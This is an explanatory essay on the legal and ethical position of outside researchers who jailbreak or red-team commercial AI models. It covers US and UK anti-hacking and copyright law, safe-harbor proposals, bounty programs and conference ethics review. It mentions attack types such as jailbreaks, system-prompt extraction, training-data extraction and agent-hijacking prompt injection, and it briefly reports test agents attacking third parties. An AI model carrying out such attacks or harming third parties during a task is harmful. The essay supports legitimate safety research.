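The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Companies can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The act doesn't define "authorization", so prosecutors and companies long argued that people who broke a website's terms no longer had it.

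*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), which *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* cited in support of its queries to Grok, tested that argument. Researchers wanted to create fake profiles and job listings on employment websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms banned false information, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to rule that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech. The judge held that breaking a public website's terms is not by itself a crime under the CFAA, partly because the opposite rule would let every website owner decide what counts as a crime. Since the researchers' plan was not a crime, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question. The ruling helps researchers, but as a trial court decision it doesn't bind other judges.

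The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't violated the CFAA. The majority held that a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, and not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can put an area off limits or only a technical barrier can.

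After *Van Buren*, an ordinary jailbreak looks fairly safe from prosecution, because the researcher has a valid account, is entitled to send the model text, and receives the model's answer. The legal position is less certain for extracting memorized text, because the researcher obtains information that the provider never meant to release. However, that text is part of a model that every customer may query, rather than stored in a separate folder. Using a flaw that displays other customers' chats is riskier, since those chats are much more like files that the researcher has no right to open.

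The Clemson team submitted its apps through the companies' normal process, so it probably didn't access anything without permission. Planting content doesn't require access to the provider's computers, because the provider's software collects the material itself. Another part of the CFAA forbids knowingly sending information or commands that intentionally cause "damage", which includes impairing the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor would struggle to apply that to a blog post about a fictional eye disease, but could much more easily apply it to hidden instructions that make someone's AI agent delete their files.

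Researchers may face greater legal risk if they continue testing after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a site's terms wasn't enough to violate the CFAA, but that Power Ventures had violated it by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter ordering it to stop. The decision predates *Van Buren*, but it suggests that someone who opens new accounts after an explicit ban is in a weaker position than someone who has only jailbroken a chatbot.

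Companies can also accuse someone of hacking without bringing a hacking claim. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and submitted evidence that its prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the newspaper's articles. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the case and described the newspaper's prompting as hacking.

### The Justice Department's policy, and what counts as security

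In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results mainly to make that type of system and its users safer. The policy does not protect someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a company.

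The policy protects researchers less than a law would, because it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

Its definition also leaves it unclear whether some AI research is covered. A chatbot that leaks other people's data clearly has a security flaw, but one that recommends white applicants over equally qualified Black ones may be working as its developers built it, and nobody has broken in. Jailbreaks fall somewhere in between, since a safeguard has failed but the result may only be an offensive paragraph. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, raised the same problem with a copyright exemption that uses nearly the same definition, and included among its examples manipulating a model into discriminating by race or gender.

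The gap may matter less in criminal law than it appears. The same 2022 policy tells prosecutors not to bring certain cases that rest only on a breach of a public website's terms, and a person who tests for bias usually asks ordinary questions from an ordinary account. The condition about avoiding harm could be a bigger obstacle for some studies. A prosecutor could reasonably doubt that the bixonimania experiment met it, because the team left a false diagnosis online for two years. However, that experiment probably didn't involve unauthorized access.

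### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so the ban has long worried people who study software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who directs the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research, but it requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the computer's owner or operator.

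In the round that began in 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, the bug bounty company HackerOne, the policy firm OpenPolicy and a group of academics asked for a broader exemption for "AI trustworthiness research", which included research on discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. They argued that providers' account requirements, rate limits and safeguards might count as the technical measures that section 1201 protects, and that fear of liability was discouraging research.

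Entertainment industry groups and an association of app developers opposed the proposed exemption. The organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that the exemption would extend to any disc player with AI in it. The opponents also made the stronger argument that contracts were stopping the research and that the Copyright Office had no power to change those contracts.

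The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) supported the exemption. It wanted to drop the condition that a system's owner or operator must agree to the research, because most such research happens without the provider's agreement. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

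In October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, the Register, recommended refusing the exemption. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. But she found that the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms, "regardless of the prohibition on circumvention in section 1201". An exemption would not stop a provider from closing an account. She then explained why each supposed barrier probably fell outside the statute:

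- **Accounts.** Breaking into a login system could violate section 1201. Using a valid password in a way that breaches the terms does not, according to most of the trial courts that have considered it. Perlmutter applied the same reasoning to a new account opened after a ban, while adding that she was not approving of the conduct.
- **Rate limits.** Researchers deal with these by making their software wait between queries, which is closer to obeying the limit than defeating it. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. Some also switch internet addresses, which on the thin evidence available didn't seem to count as circumvention either.
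- **Safeguards.** A filter or a model's trained refusals don't lock anyone out, because an almost unlimited number of other prompts get through. A jailbreak is one more prompt, and the system processes it like the rest.

The NTIA agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but not entirely about jailbreaks. It thought a jailbreak that extracted a provider's hidden system prompt would be circumvention, because the model had been trained not to reveal that text. It concluded that researchers needed protection, both for that reason and because it believed those who said section 1201 discouraged them.

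Perlmutter wanted firmer evidence. Supporters hadn't named a project that anyone had abandoned because of section 1201, and neither Baidu nor Midjourney appeared to have threatened a claim under it. She also thought that granting an unnecessary exemption could backfire by implying that other, similar research was illegal. She declined the NTIA's suggestion to read the existing security exemption broadly enough to include some trustworthiness research. Nobody had asked for that change through the proper procedure, and the condition about permission would have remained.

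She was also reluctant to let researchers use other companies' servers without a legal right to do so. Large models are expensive to run, and she would have had to consider whether the cost of such research might lead providers to cut back free or cheap services.

The Librarian followed Perlmutter's recommendation in a three-year rule that took effect on October 28, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The refusal still helps researchers because it includes a detailed official opinion that ordinary jailbreak prompts probably don't violate section 1201, although courts are free to disagree. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might want to act. She also invited researchers to return in the next round, whose exemptions would take effect in October 2027, if they could show that the statute itself was hindering their work.

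### The UK Computer Misuse Act

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. The basic offense carries up to two years in prison, and the act has no defense for research in the public interest. Access is unauthorized if the person in control hasn't consented to access "of the kind in question". A provider that bans safety testing could argue that it never consented to that kind of access, so its terms may matter more in Britain than in the United States after *Van Buren*.

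In late 2025, the British government committed to revising the act, as disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, notes in *Above the Parapets*. That December, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was considering a legal defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. If the defense applied only to security flaws, it would raise the same problem as the American policy, and a British researcher testing a chatbot for racial bias might still have to rely on the provider's consent.

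### How legal risk affects researchers

The Copyright Office had asked for concrete examples of legal risk changing what researchers do. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) collects many, although it covers computer science in general and not only AI. Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the US and UK who had faced legal risk. These researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together supported thousands of researchers. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026 and lasted 54 hours in total.

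The researchers mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, followed by the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, 2026). Fraud is a concern because researchers sometimes hide their identity or invent one, for example to see which advertisements a platform shows to different people. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that governments may have a motive to use criminal law against research they dislike, such as work on political disinformation.

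Some interviewees had abandoned projects, withdrawn talks or left a research area. Others had found vulnerabilities and kept them secret for fear of the consequences, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Three people described offers of large sums for their stockpiles and their silence, sometimes from buyers they couldn't identify. A law that discourages someone from reporting a flaw can therefore leave the public less safe than if nobody had found it. The personal harm could also be severe. One participant spent many months in custody, and another lost weight after receiving legal threats over graduate school research.

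Researchers who hired their own lawyers were mostly glad they had. Experiences with university lawyers were more often negative than positive, and one participant warned that they "are there to protect the university". People who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. A legal threat could be expensive and disruptive even if it had little basis and the company never followed it up, so court rulings like *Van Buren* remove only part of the risk.

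The study can't show how common any of this is, because Park and Thomas deliberately recruited people who had run into legal risk. Other researchers ignore the terms and are never contacted about it. Gizmodo reported that some participants in an older interview study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, thought terms of service were unenforceable and carried on with their work. They were probably too confident, since American courts often enforce terms that users must click to accept.

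### Is it wrong to break the terms?

The ethical case for obeying the terms is that researchers agreed to them voluntarily, and a person who clicks "accept" while planning a jailbreak makes a promise in bad faith. *The Menlo Report*'s principle of respect for law also supports obeying them. The practical worry is that if researchers may ignore any rule they consider unjustified, careless ones will ignore good rules too, and a provider watching its logs can't easily tell careful or careless researchers from criminals.

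Researchers can reply that they have no real choice about accepting such terms. They can't negotiate, and because several large providers ban much the same conduct, refusing the terms often means not studying the product people actually use. A weaker reply is that hardly anyone really agrees to the terms. Newman and Sawicki (2026) write in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that users seldom read or understand them, although the terms can radically change users' rights. Researchers, however, ought to have read them.

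A study might embarrass the company that wrote the terms of service. If agreeing to those terms settled whether the study was acceptable, the company could veto scrutiny of itself, just as it could if researchers needed its permission. In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 already limits similar control by voiding any clause in a standard-form contract that forbids customers to publish honest reviews. Congress didn't write the act with jailbreaks in mind, and it protects the review but not what the reviewer did to the product beforehand. But it rests on the same idea, that a company shouldn't be able to use fine print to silence accurate criticism.

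This argument justifies breaking only the clauses that prevent scrutiny. It does not cover limits on traffic, for example, which also protect other customers. A promise also counts for more when the two sides actually negotiated it. A researcher who negotiates special access to an unreleased model and then breaks the conditions has betrayed someone who trusted them and made it harder for the next researcher to get access. If testing an open-weight model would answer the research question just as well, there is no reason to break a promise to a provider.

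Review boards have little reason to settle these legal questions. The federal criteria for approving a study concern its participants and don't mention contracts with other parties. A university can add its own requirements, and an ethics committee can give advice, as the University of Zurich's did when it told the Reddit researchers to follow the forum's rules. But a board's approval doesn't release a researcher from a contract, and a provider can still close the researcher's account.

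## Proposals for a legal safe harbor

A provider can promise in advance not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Software companies have long offered this kind of promise, called a safe harbor, to people who report security flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to extend it to people who attack their models. Most of the 23 authors worked at universities, and several had published jailbreaks of commercial chatbots. Midjourney had banned another, the artist Reid Southen. More than 350 people signed an open letter making the same request (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, 2025).

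### The two promises

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. Both apply only to researchers who follow the provider's vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for finding and reporting flaws.

In the legal part, the provider promises not to sue. It agrees to treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, to bring no claim under section 1201 of the copyright law, and to waive any of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the provider will make it known that the research was in good faith.

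The proposed safe harbor would cover tests for any output that the provider's usage policy forbids. A researcher who shows that a chatbot writes racist job references would have the same protection as one who finds leaked passwords. The Justice Department's 2022 policy, by contrast, covers only research into security flaws.

Longpre and colleagues write that a company's safe harbor promise protects researchers from civil claims but not from prosecution. This may understate the protection. The main offenses under the CFAA depend on a lack of authorization, so written permission from the provider ought to make prosecution harder too. Such permission could matter even more under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, where liability depends on consent.

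The technical part protects researchers' accounts, which a provider could still close after promising not to sue. The provider would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and restore wrongly closed accounts. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might hurt the company. Klyman and colleagues later proposed that vetted researchers should also have relief from rate limits.

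Account closures probably deter researchers without close ties to the AI companies more than others. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that these researchers fear losing access and may also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies.

In return, a researcher would have to meet four main conditions:

- Test only the systems that the provider has placed in scope.
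- Report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- Avoid violating privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data or harming users' experience.
- Never intentionally access other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

An ordinary jailbreak study meets these conditions easily. Nasr and colleagues, who extracted ChatGPT's training data, would have had more trouble because they collected memorized passages in bulk to measure the problem. A strict reading of the last condition would have required them to stop at the first passage that exposed a stranger's data. They could have reported that a leak existed but not how big it was, which a provider may need to know before deciding how urgently to act.

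The bixonimania experiment would probably fail the third condition, if a false diagnosis counts as harming a user's experience. A safe harbor on these terms therefore mostly protects experiments that were unlikely to hurt anyone. That protection is still useful, because those are the experiments that providers' terms forbid most thoroughly.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies give up this discretion. A company that keeps it can withdraw protection from any researcher who embarrasses the company.

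Under these proposals, good faith would be judged afterwards, from what the researcher did, and if necessary in court. The idea comes from a 2022 proposal by Abdo and colleagues for research on social media. That proposal would protect anyone who follows its rules. The drawback is that someone planning an unusual experiment can't be sure beforehand that it is covered.

Account suspensions need a faster remedy, because a provider's software may flag an account after a few dozen harmful prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent organizations decide who gets access. A university, public body or nonprofit would hold its own API keys, authorize its researchers to use them, and take responsibility for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data. They proposed a pilot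 through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that already distributes AI companies' credits to researchers, and wanted its partners to include foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI.

If companies won't share that power, the fallback is a fair appeals process. The paper's most detailed proposal combines appeals with advance registration. Before starting, researchers register their names, affiliation, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When software flags an account, the provider's staff look for a registration and may suspend the account if there isn't one. Otherwise, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the prompts match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without notice. If the provider still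 suspends the researcher, they can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer in about 30 days. The provider may also ask the researcher's department whether it stands behind the work.

Checking affiliation is hard to reconcile with the principle that protection should depend on conduct. Southen is the only author the paper lists without an institution, so his own account would have failed the check.

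Universities might also be cautious gatekeepers, because a university that is responsible for every misuse of its keys has a reason to turn away the riskiest projects. Several researchers whom Park and Thomas interviewed had already found university lawyers unhelpful. Longpre and colleagues worry more that companies could choose a handful of partners and leave out the most critical researchers.

### Company policies in 2024

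Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None had a full safe harbor for research beyond security. OpenAI came closest. It added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the paper. Cohere's usage policy allowed deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks if the tester reported the results immediately, but it included no explicit legal promise. Meta's safe harbor covered attempts to extract training data from its Llama 2 model, but Meta alone decided who qualified.

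The companies also differed in how they treated suspended users. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They found that only Google and Inflection gave users much of a reason for an enforcement decision. They also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. Most wanted to stay anonymous, so the paper gives few details.

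The comparison is now history. Inflection and Midjourney matter less to this field than they did, and the others have rewritten their programs.

### What the companies offer now

Companies have since begun to pay for some jailbreaks, mostly on condition that the finder keeps them confidential. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that makes a model give detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a model for testing. They may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

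Outside that program, jailbreakers have little protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to sue people who look for conventional security flaws, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks but does not promise them immunity. It generally presumes good faith in those who follow its rules, but it reserves the final decision.

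OpenAI's position has become less clear. In July 2024, its bounty terms promised a safe harbor for "model issues research" and took precedence over any conflicting agreement. The company paid nothing for jailbreaks, explaining that model safety problems aren't discrete bugs that it can fix directly. By June 2026, OpenAI's main disclosure page referred researchers to the bounty program for the rules. The usage policies of November 2026 forbid unsolicited safety testing. Anyone planning to rely on the 2024 promise would be wise to get written confirmation from OpenAI.

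In March 2026, OpenAI widened what it pays for by opening a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts, among other things, indirect prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time. This is a real change because the harm falls on users. Jailbreaks remain outside the program except in private campaigns. Researchers accepted into OpenAI's biology campaign sign a non-disclosure agreement, as they do at Anthropic.

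Google launched a bounty for AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are out of scope, though Google encourages people to report them by other means. xAI likewise directs jailbreak reports to a safety email address, separate from its bounty.

Some companies also commission outside testing. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI selects a network of external red-teamers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. All these programs help the people they admit, but the 2024 proposal was written for uninvited researchers who want to publish, and the programs don't help them.

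### Reporting flaws to everyone they affect

Longpre, Klyman and many of the same colleagues returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written with software security specialists. They start from the fact that a jailbreak of one company's model often works on others. A researcher who tells only one provider may therefore leave the other providers' customers exposed, along with the customers of every business that has built a product on an affected model.

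One proposal would create a standard form for reporting AI flaws and standard rules of engagement for the people who look for them. Every provider would run a disclosure program that accepts reports of a broad range of flaws and includes a legal safe harbor. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the organizations it concerns.

Many security flaws in conventional software receive a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog so that different companies know they are discussing the same problem. OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers excludes jailbreaks and other problems of model behavior. The exclusion has some basis, since a jailbreak may stop working after an update and nobody can patch it as they would a faulty line of code. But without some equivalent, each researcher has to work out whom to tell.

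### HackerOne's safe harbor

HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. The safe harbor is a standard promise that HackerOne's customers can adopt. HackerOne says it aligns with several recommendations, including those in the 2025 paper.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. It agrees not to sue or report researchers, to exempt them from terms of service that would interfere with their research, and to support them if third parties bring claims (HackerOne, 2026). The commitments announced at launch are legal ones and do not include keeping a researcher's account open.

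HackerOne defines good-faith security research in nearly the same words as the Justice Department. The AI version goes further and extends to "probing model behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses, or robustness issues", so it plainly includes jailbreaks. The limits are also fairly clear:

- The company must own or control the AI system, so a business that rents a model from OpenAI can't authorize attacks on OpenAI.
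- The researcher must report the work to the company while its program is active.
- Adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which systems the company has opened to testing. It could apparently display the badge and still leave its main chatbot off the list.

HackerOne's guidance is closer to the 2024 proposal than the AI companies' own policies are. Under that guidance, neither the company nor the researcher should decide alone whether research was in good faith, and the company may not withdraw protection retroactively. If they can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. But HackerOne doesn't name anyone to resolve disputes, and AI research has few established practices.

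The weak point of HackerOne's AI safe harbor is adoption, because companies have to opt in, whereas the older safe harbor for conventional security research is on by default in every new program. The launch announcement for the AI version names no company that had opted in. It lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor.

### The EU's code of practice

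The most concrete commitment by large providers is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to these models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish criteria for choosing among applicants. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat.

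A signatory to the code can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days, whereas the bounties let a company keep a jailbreak secret indefinitely. Like the 2024 proposal, the code protects against retaliation through both lawsuits and suspensions. Its weakness is that the company still picks the evaluators, so it does not cover a student with an ordinary account who has never applied.

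### Proposals to Congress

In July 2023, many large AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A year later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo to Congress, reported that several companies had said they would change nothing until the government made them. The companies' lawyers saw no reason to take on a risk that the law didn't require.

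The memo proposes adding AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would create a safe harbor for research on social media. As drafted, the bill probably did not cover services such as OpenAI's API. The three authors also wrote text for the annual defense bill. Congress had already told the Defense Department to set up a bug bounty for AI models, and the new text would have extended it beyond security flaws to "unsafe model behaviors". The expanded bounty would have paid some researchers without protecting the rest from lawsuits.

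By February 2025, Klyman and colleagues were recommending that policymakers mandate safe harbors if companies didn't adopt them, and pointed out that the EU already required protections for research on social media platforms. Unlike a company's promise, legislation could bind the companies least willing to be tested and stop a company from rewriting its policy after an embarrassing paper. It would also let legislators, not the provider, define good faith.

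### Cover for malicious users

Criminals could abuse a safe harbor by calling themselves researchers. In their memo, Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because the UK AI Security Institute had the providers' permission for its test in July 2026 and its agents still attacked third parties. Longpre and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the risk of misuse, but they accept that others may disagree, and they want more evidence about the trade-off.

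The legal safe harbor seems hard to abuse. Someone who uses a jailbreak to commit fraud has broken both the law and the safe harbor's conditions, so the company's promise no longer protects them. A company's waiver of its terms is also unlikely to encourage criminals who are already willing to risk prison.

The technical safe harbor is more open to abuse because it applies while the queries are still arriving. Someone who registered under false pretenses, or stole a researcher's API key, might keep an account longer than an ordinary customer sending the same prompts would. Advance registration reduces this risk because staff can compare the prompts with the registered plan. A student who registered a study of political bias, for example, would have no reason to ask about nerve agents. But registration also prevents researchers from following an unexpected result very far without amending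 their plan.

The opposite worry is that companies can control safe harbors too easily. All the voluntary schemes rely on disclosure policies that the companies write. A provider can declare its weakest product out of scope, or demand silence for as long as it likes, and still truthfully say that it protects everyone who follows the rules. HackerOne's standard wording and the EU's limit on delays each remove some of that freedom, but companies can still choose whom and what to cover, so the case for legislation looks stronger now than in 2024.

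### Testing for child sexual abuse images

A company's promise of safe harbor is not enough to protect researchers who test whether its image generator will produce sexual images of children. The test is important, but the evidence would be an illegal image, and the company can't make it legal. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly prompting a model for some kinds of content, especially images and video, can be a crime even if the purpose is red-teaming.

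US federal law makes it a crime to possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. A tester whose prompt produces such an image possesses it as soon as it arrives. The law provides a defense for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This might protect a researcher who received one by accident, but it doesn't help a team that sets out to measure how often a safeguard fails.

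English law allows a person to argue that they had a legitimate reason for possessing such an image. That defense doesn't cover making one, and the courts have held that downloading an image counts as making it. A separate defense covers people who need to make an image to prevent or investigate crime, but a researcher would have to convince a court that a routine safety test was necessary for that purpose.

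In November 2025, the British government proposed a more direct solution in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would be able to authorize particular AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Because the government would choose the testers in advance, nobody would have to argue afterwards about whether they acted in good faith. Academics without authorization would have to work with an authorized tester. This approach would be bad for most research on chatbots, because it lets the government decide who may criticize a product. It seems right for this case, because each successful test creates something that nobody should have and that may resemble a real child.

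Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbors for this kind of testing. They thought a guarantee might need a statute, although a policy statement from prosecutors could help. In the meantime, researchers can look for indirect evidence by testing whether a generator will produce sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it can depict children in harmless scenes. A model that does both may be able to combine them. These tests can't show whether a safeguard against the combination works, which is what the provider most needs to know.

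### Board approval as evidence of good faith

None of these schemes requires a review board's approval. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers would give their affiliation and plans on a registration form, and a provider with doubts would contact the researcher's department rather than an ethics board. Approval could still help a researcher whose account has been suspended, by showing that someone independent had read a description of the work and its risks before the study began.

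Ethics board approval would be weak proof of good faith. A board that looks at an ordinary jailbreak study will probably answer that it is not human subjects research. A provider that took this answer as proof of good faith would repeat the mistake conferences made in the Linux and Encore cases. Even full approval is limited evidence, because the board approves a plan and good faith depends mostly on what the researcher then did. A provider could reasonably count approval in a researcher's favor, but it should also read the plan.

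Requiring approval would also exclude people who have no review board, including hobbyists, journalists, artists like Southen, and academics whose institutions lack one. A safe harbor that depends on conduct can protect them all. Account access seems to require some form of identification, so a nonprofit could vouch for these people as a university does for its staff.

A legal safe harbor might lead more projects to get ethics review. Klyman and colleagues mention that some research organizations carry out legal or institutional reviews, and that terms of service might deter these reviews unless companies make an exception for research. A researcher who submits a jailbreak study to a university today may be describing a planned breach of contract to its administrators. A safe harbor would make asking for review less risky.

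A safe harbor is an agreement between the provider and the researcher, so users are not party to it. They benefit from its conditions on privacy and avoiding harm, and may also benefit if fewer researchers keep flaws secret for fear of a lawsuit. But nobody has to tell users that an experiment affected them, or compensate them for it.

A provider also can't waive a user's rights. If a researcher extracted and published someone's medical history, that person could still sue. Under both the 2024 proposal and HackerOne's version, the provider agrees to speak up for a good-faith researcher when a third party sues, so it might have to support the researcher against its own customer.

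Providers could address some of this in their rules of engagement, for example by requiring researchers who plant false content to remove it by a fixed date or to publish a correction where chatbots will retrieve it. The conditions that Longpre and colleagues drafted contain nothing this specific, probably because they were adapted from security research, where the usual target is a computer and a careful tester can often avoid involving its users.

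## Ethics review by conferences and other bodies

Security conferences have begun to ask about people an attack might affect who are not covered by a safe harbor or a university board. A safe harbor governs dealings between a researcher and a provider, and a university board protects the people a study is about. If patients read false information planted in an attack, a conference can ask the author what happened to them, even if a board has found that the study had no human subjects.

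### How conferences came to review ethics

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of review back to the 2000s. At that time, a program committee, the researchers who select a conference's papers, could still meet in one room and discuss every submission. The chairs could monitor ethics without written rules. Studies of leaked personal data and of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) then started the arguments that led to *The Menlo Report*.

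The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. USENIX Security was the first to mention research ethics in its call for papers, with a single sentence in 2013, and the other three had followed by 2017. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security introduced ethics committees in 2022. USENIX Security's first committee was fairly informal and had 15 experienced reviewers.

Nine of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed cited the Linux study as a reason for these changes, though one called it only "a catalyst". The changes also had practical reasons. Submissions have more than doubled since 2020, so no committee can discuss them all together. Many countries also have no review boards, so a conference can be the first independent body to ask about ethics. ACM CCS still has no central committee and leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

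### From submission to decision

To present a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot at USENIX Security in August 2026, a team submitting in the second round had to register its paper by January 29. When registering, the authors attested that they had considered the ethics of the research, believed they had acted ethically, and had ethical plans for what came next. The full paper was due on February 5, with an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". The chairs could reject a paper unread if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

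Reviewers then read the paper and can flag it for the ethics committee. Committee chairs interviewed by Hantke and colleagues said that one or two members usually examine a flagged paper and question the authors through the submission website. The committee recommends an outcome, but only the program chairs can reject the paper. In this round, the authors had a week in April to respond to reviewers, and the decision came on May 14. The chairs could accept the paper, accept it on condition of small changes within two weeks, or reject it.

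Researchers can still fix some problems at this stage. A team that forgot to tell the provider about a flaw can do so now, although USENIX may reject the paper if the team had no good reason to wait. Researchers cannot undo harm to a user who has already acted on a false answer.

The committee's review also depends on a reviewer flagging the paper. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed worried that reviewers who focus on the technical side miss ethical problems, and one suggested that the committee read a random sample of unflagged papers.

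### The USENIX rules on live services

For its 2025 conference, USENIX told all authors to discuss the ethics of their work, even if they saw no need. The accompanying guidelines cover experiments conducted without informed consent on live services, including interfaces "that give access to otherwise non-public algorithms or models", a description that fits commercial chatbots.

Before an experiment that attacks a deployed AI system, researchers should work out how much of the provider's computing and staff time it could use, whether it could corrupt the system, and how it could harm ordinary customers. They should reduce even small risks by running a smaller experiment or choosing another method, including one that is harder to carry out. The paper should explain why the chosen method was necessary.

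Under the guidelines, researchers can't justify an experiment just by citing a similar one, because earlier results may have already provided much of the benefit. This is a problem for jailbreak research. The first paper to show that a chatbot's refusals are easy to get around taught people a lot, but the fiftieth may teach them very little, and the provider's staff still have to deal with it.

The 2026 rules turned this advice into a required stakeholder analysis, unless the authors could justify another approach. It has four parts:

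- **Stakeholders.** The authors list everyone whom the research might affect, including companies, society at large and themselves.
- **Impacts.** They describe what the experiment did to each group and what publication might do, now or later. A violation of someone's rights counts even if it causes no tangible harm.
- **Mitigations.** They explain how they reduced the harms and which ones they left in place.
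- **Decision.** They give their reasons for doing the research and, separately, for publishing it.

USENIX does not accept a review board's approval as sufficient, because boards "are not expected to understand computer security research well". Under its rules, it is also unethical for researchers to foresee a harm, proceed anyway, and then describe how others might avoid it.

Under the 2025 guidelines, a paper was supposed to justify any violation of terms of service. The 2026 version requires authors to have weighed the risks and decided that the violation was appropriate, but they can leave the details out of the paper. Allowing this omission seems sensible, since a provider could use a published explanation as evidence in a lawsuit.

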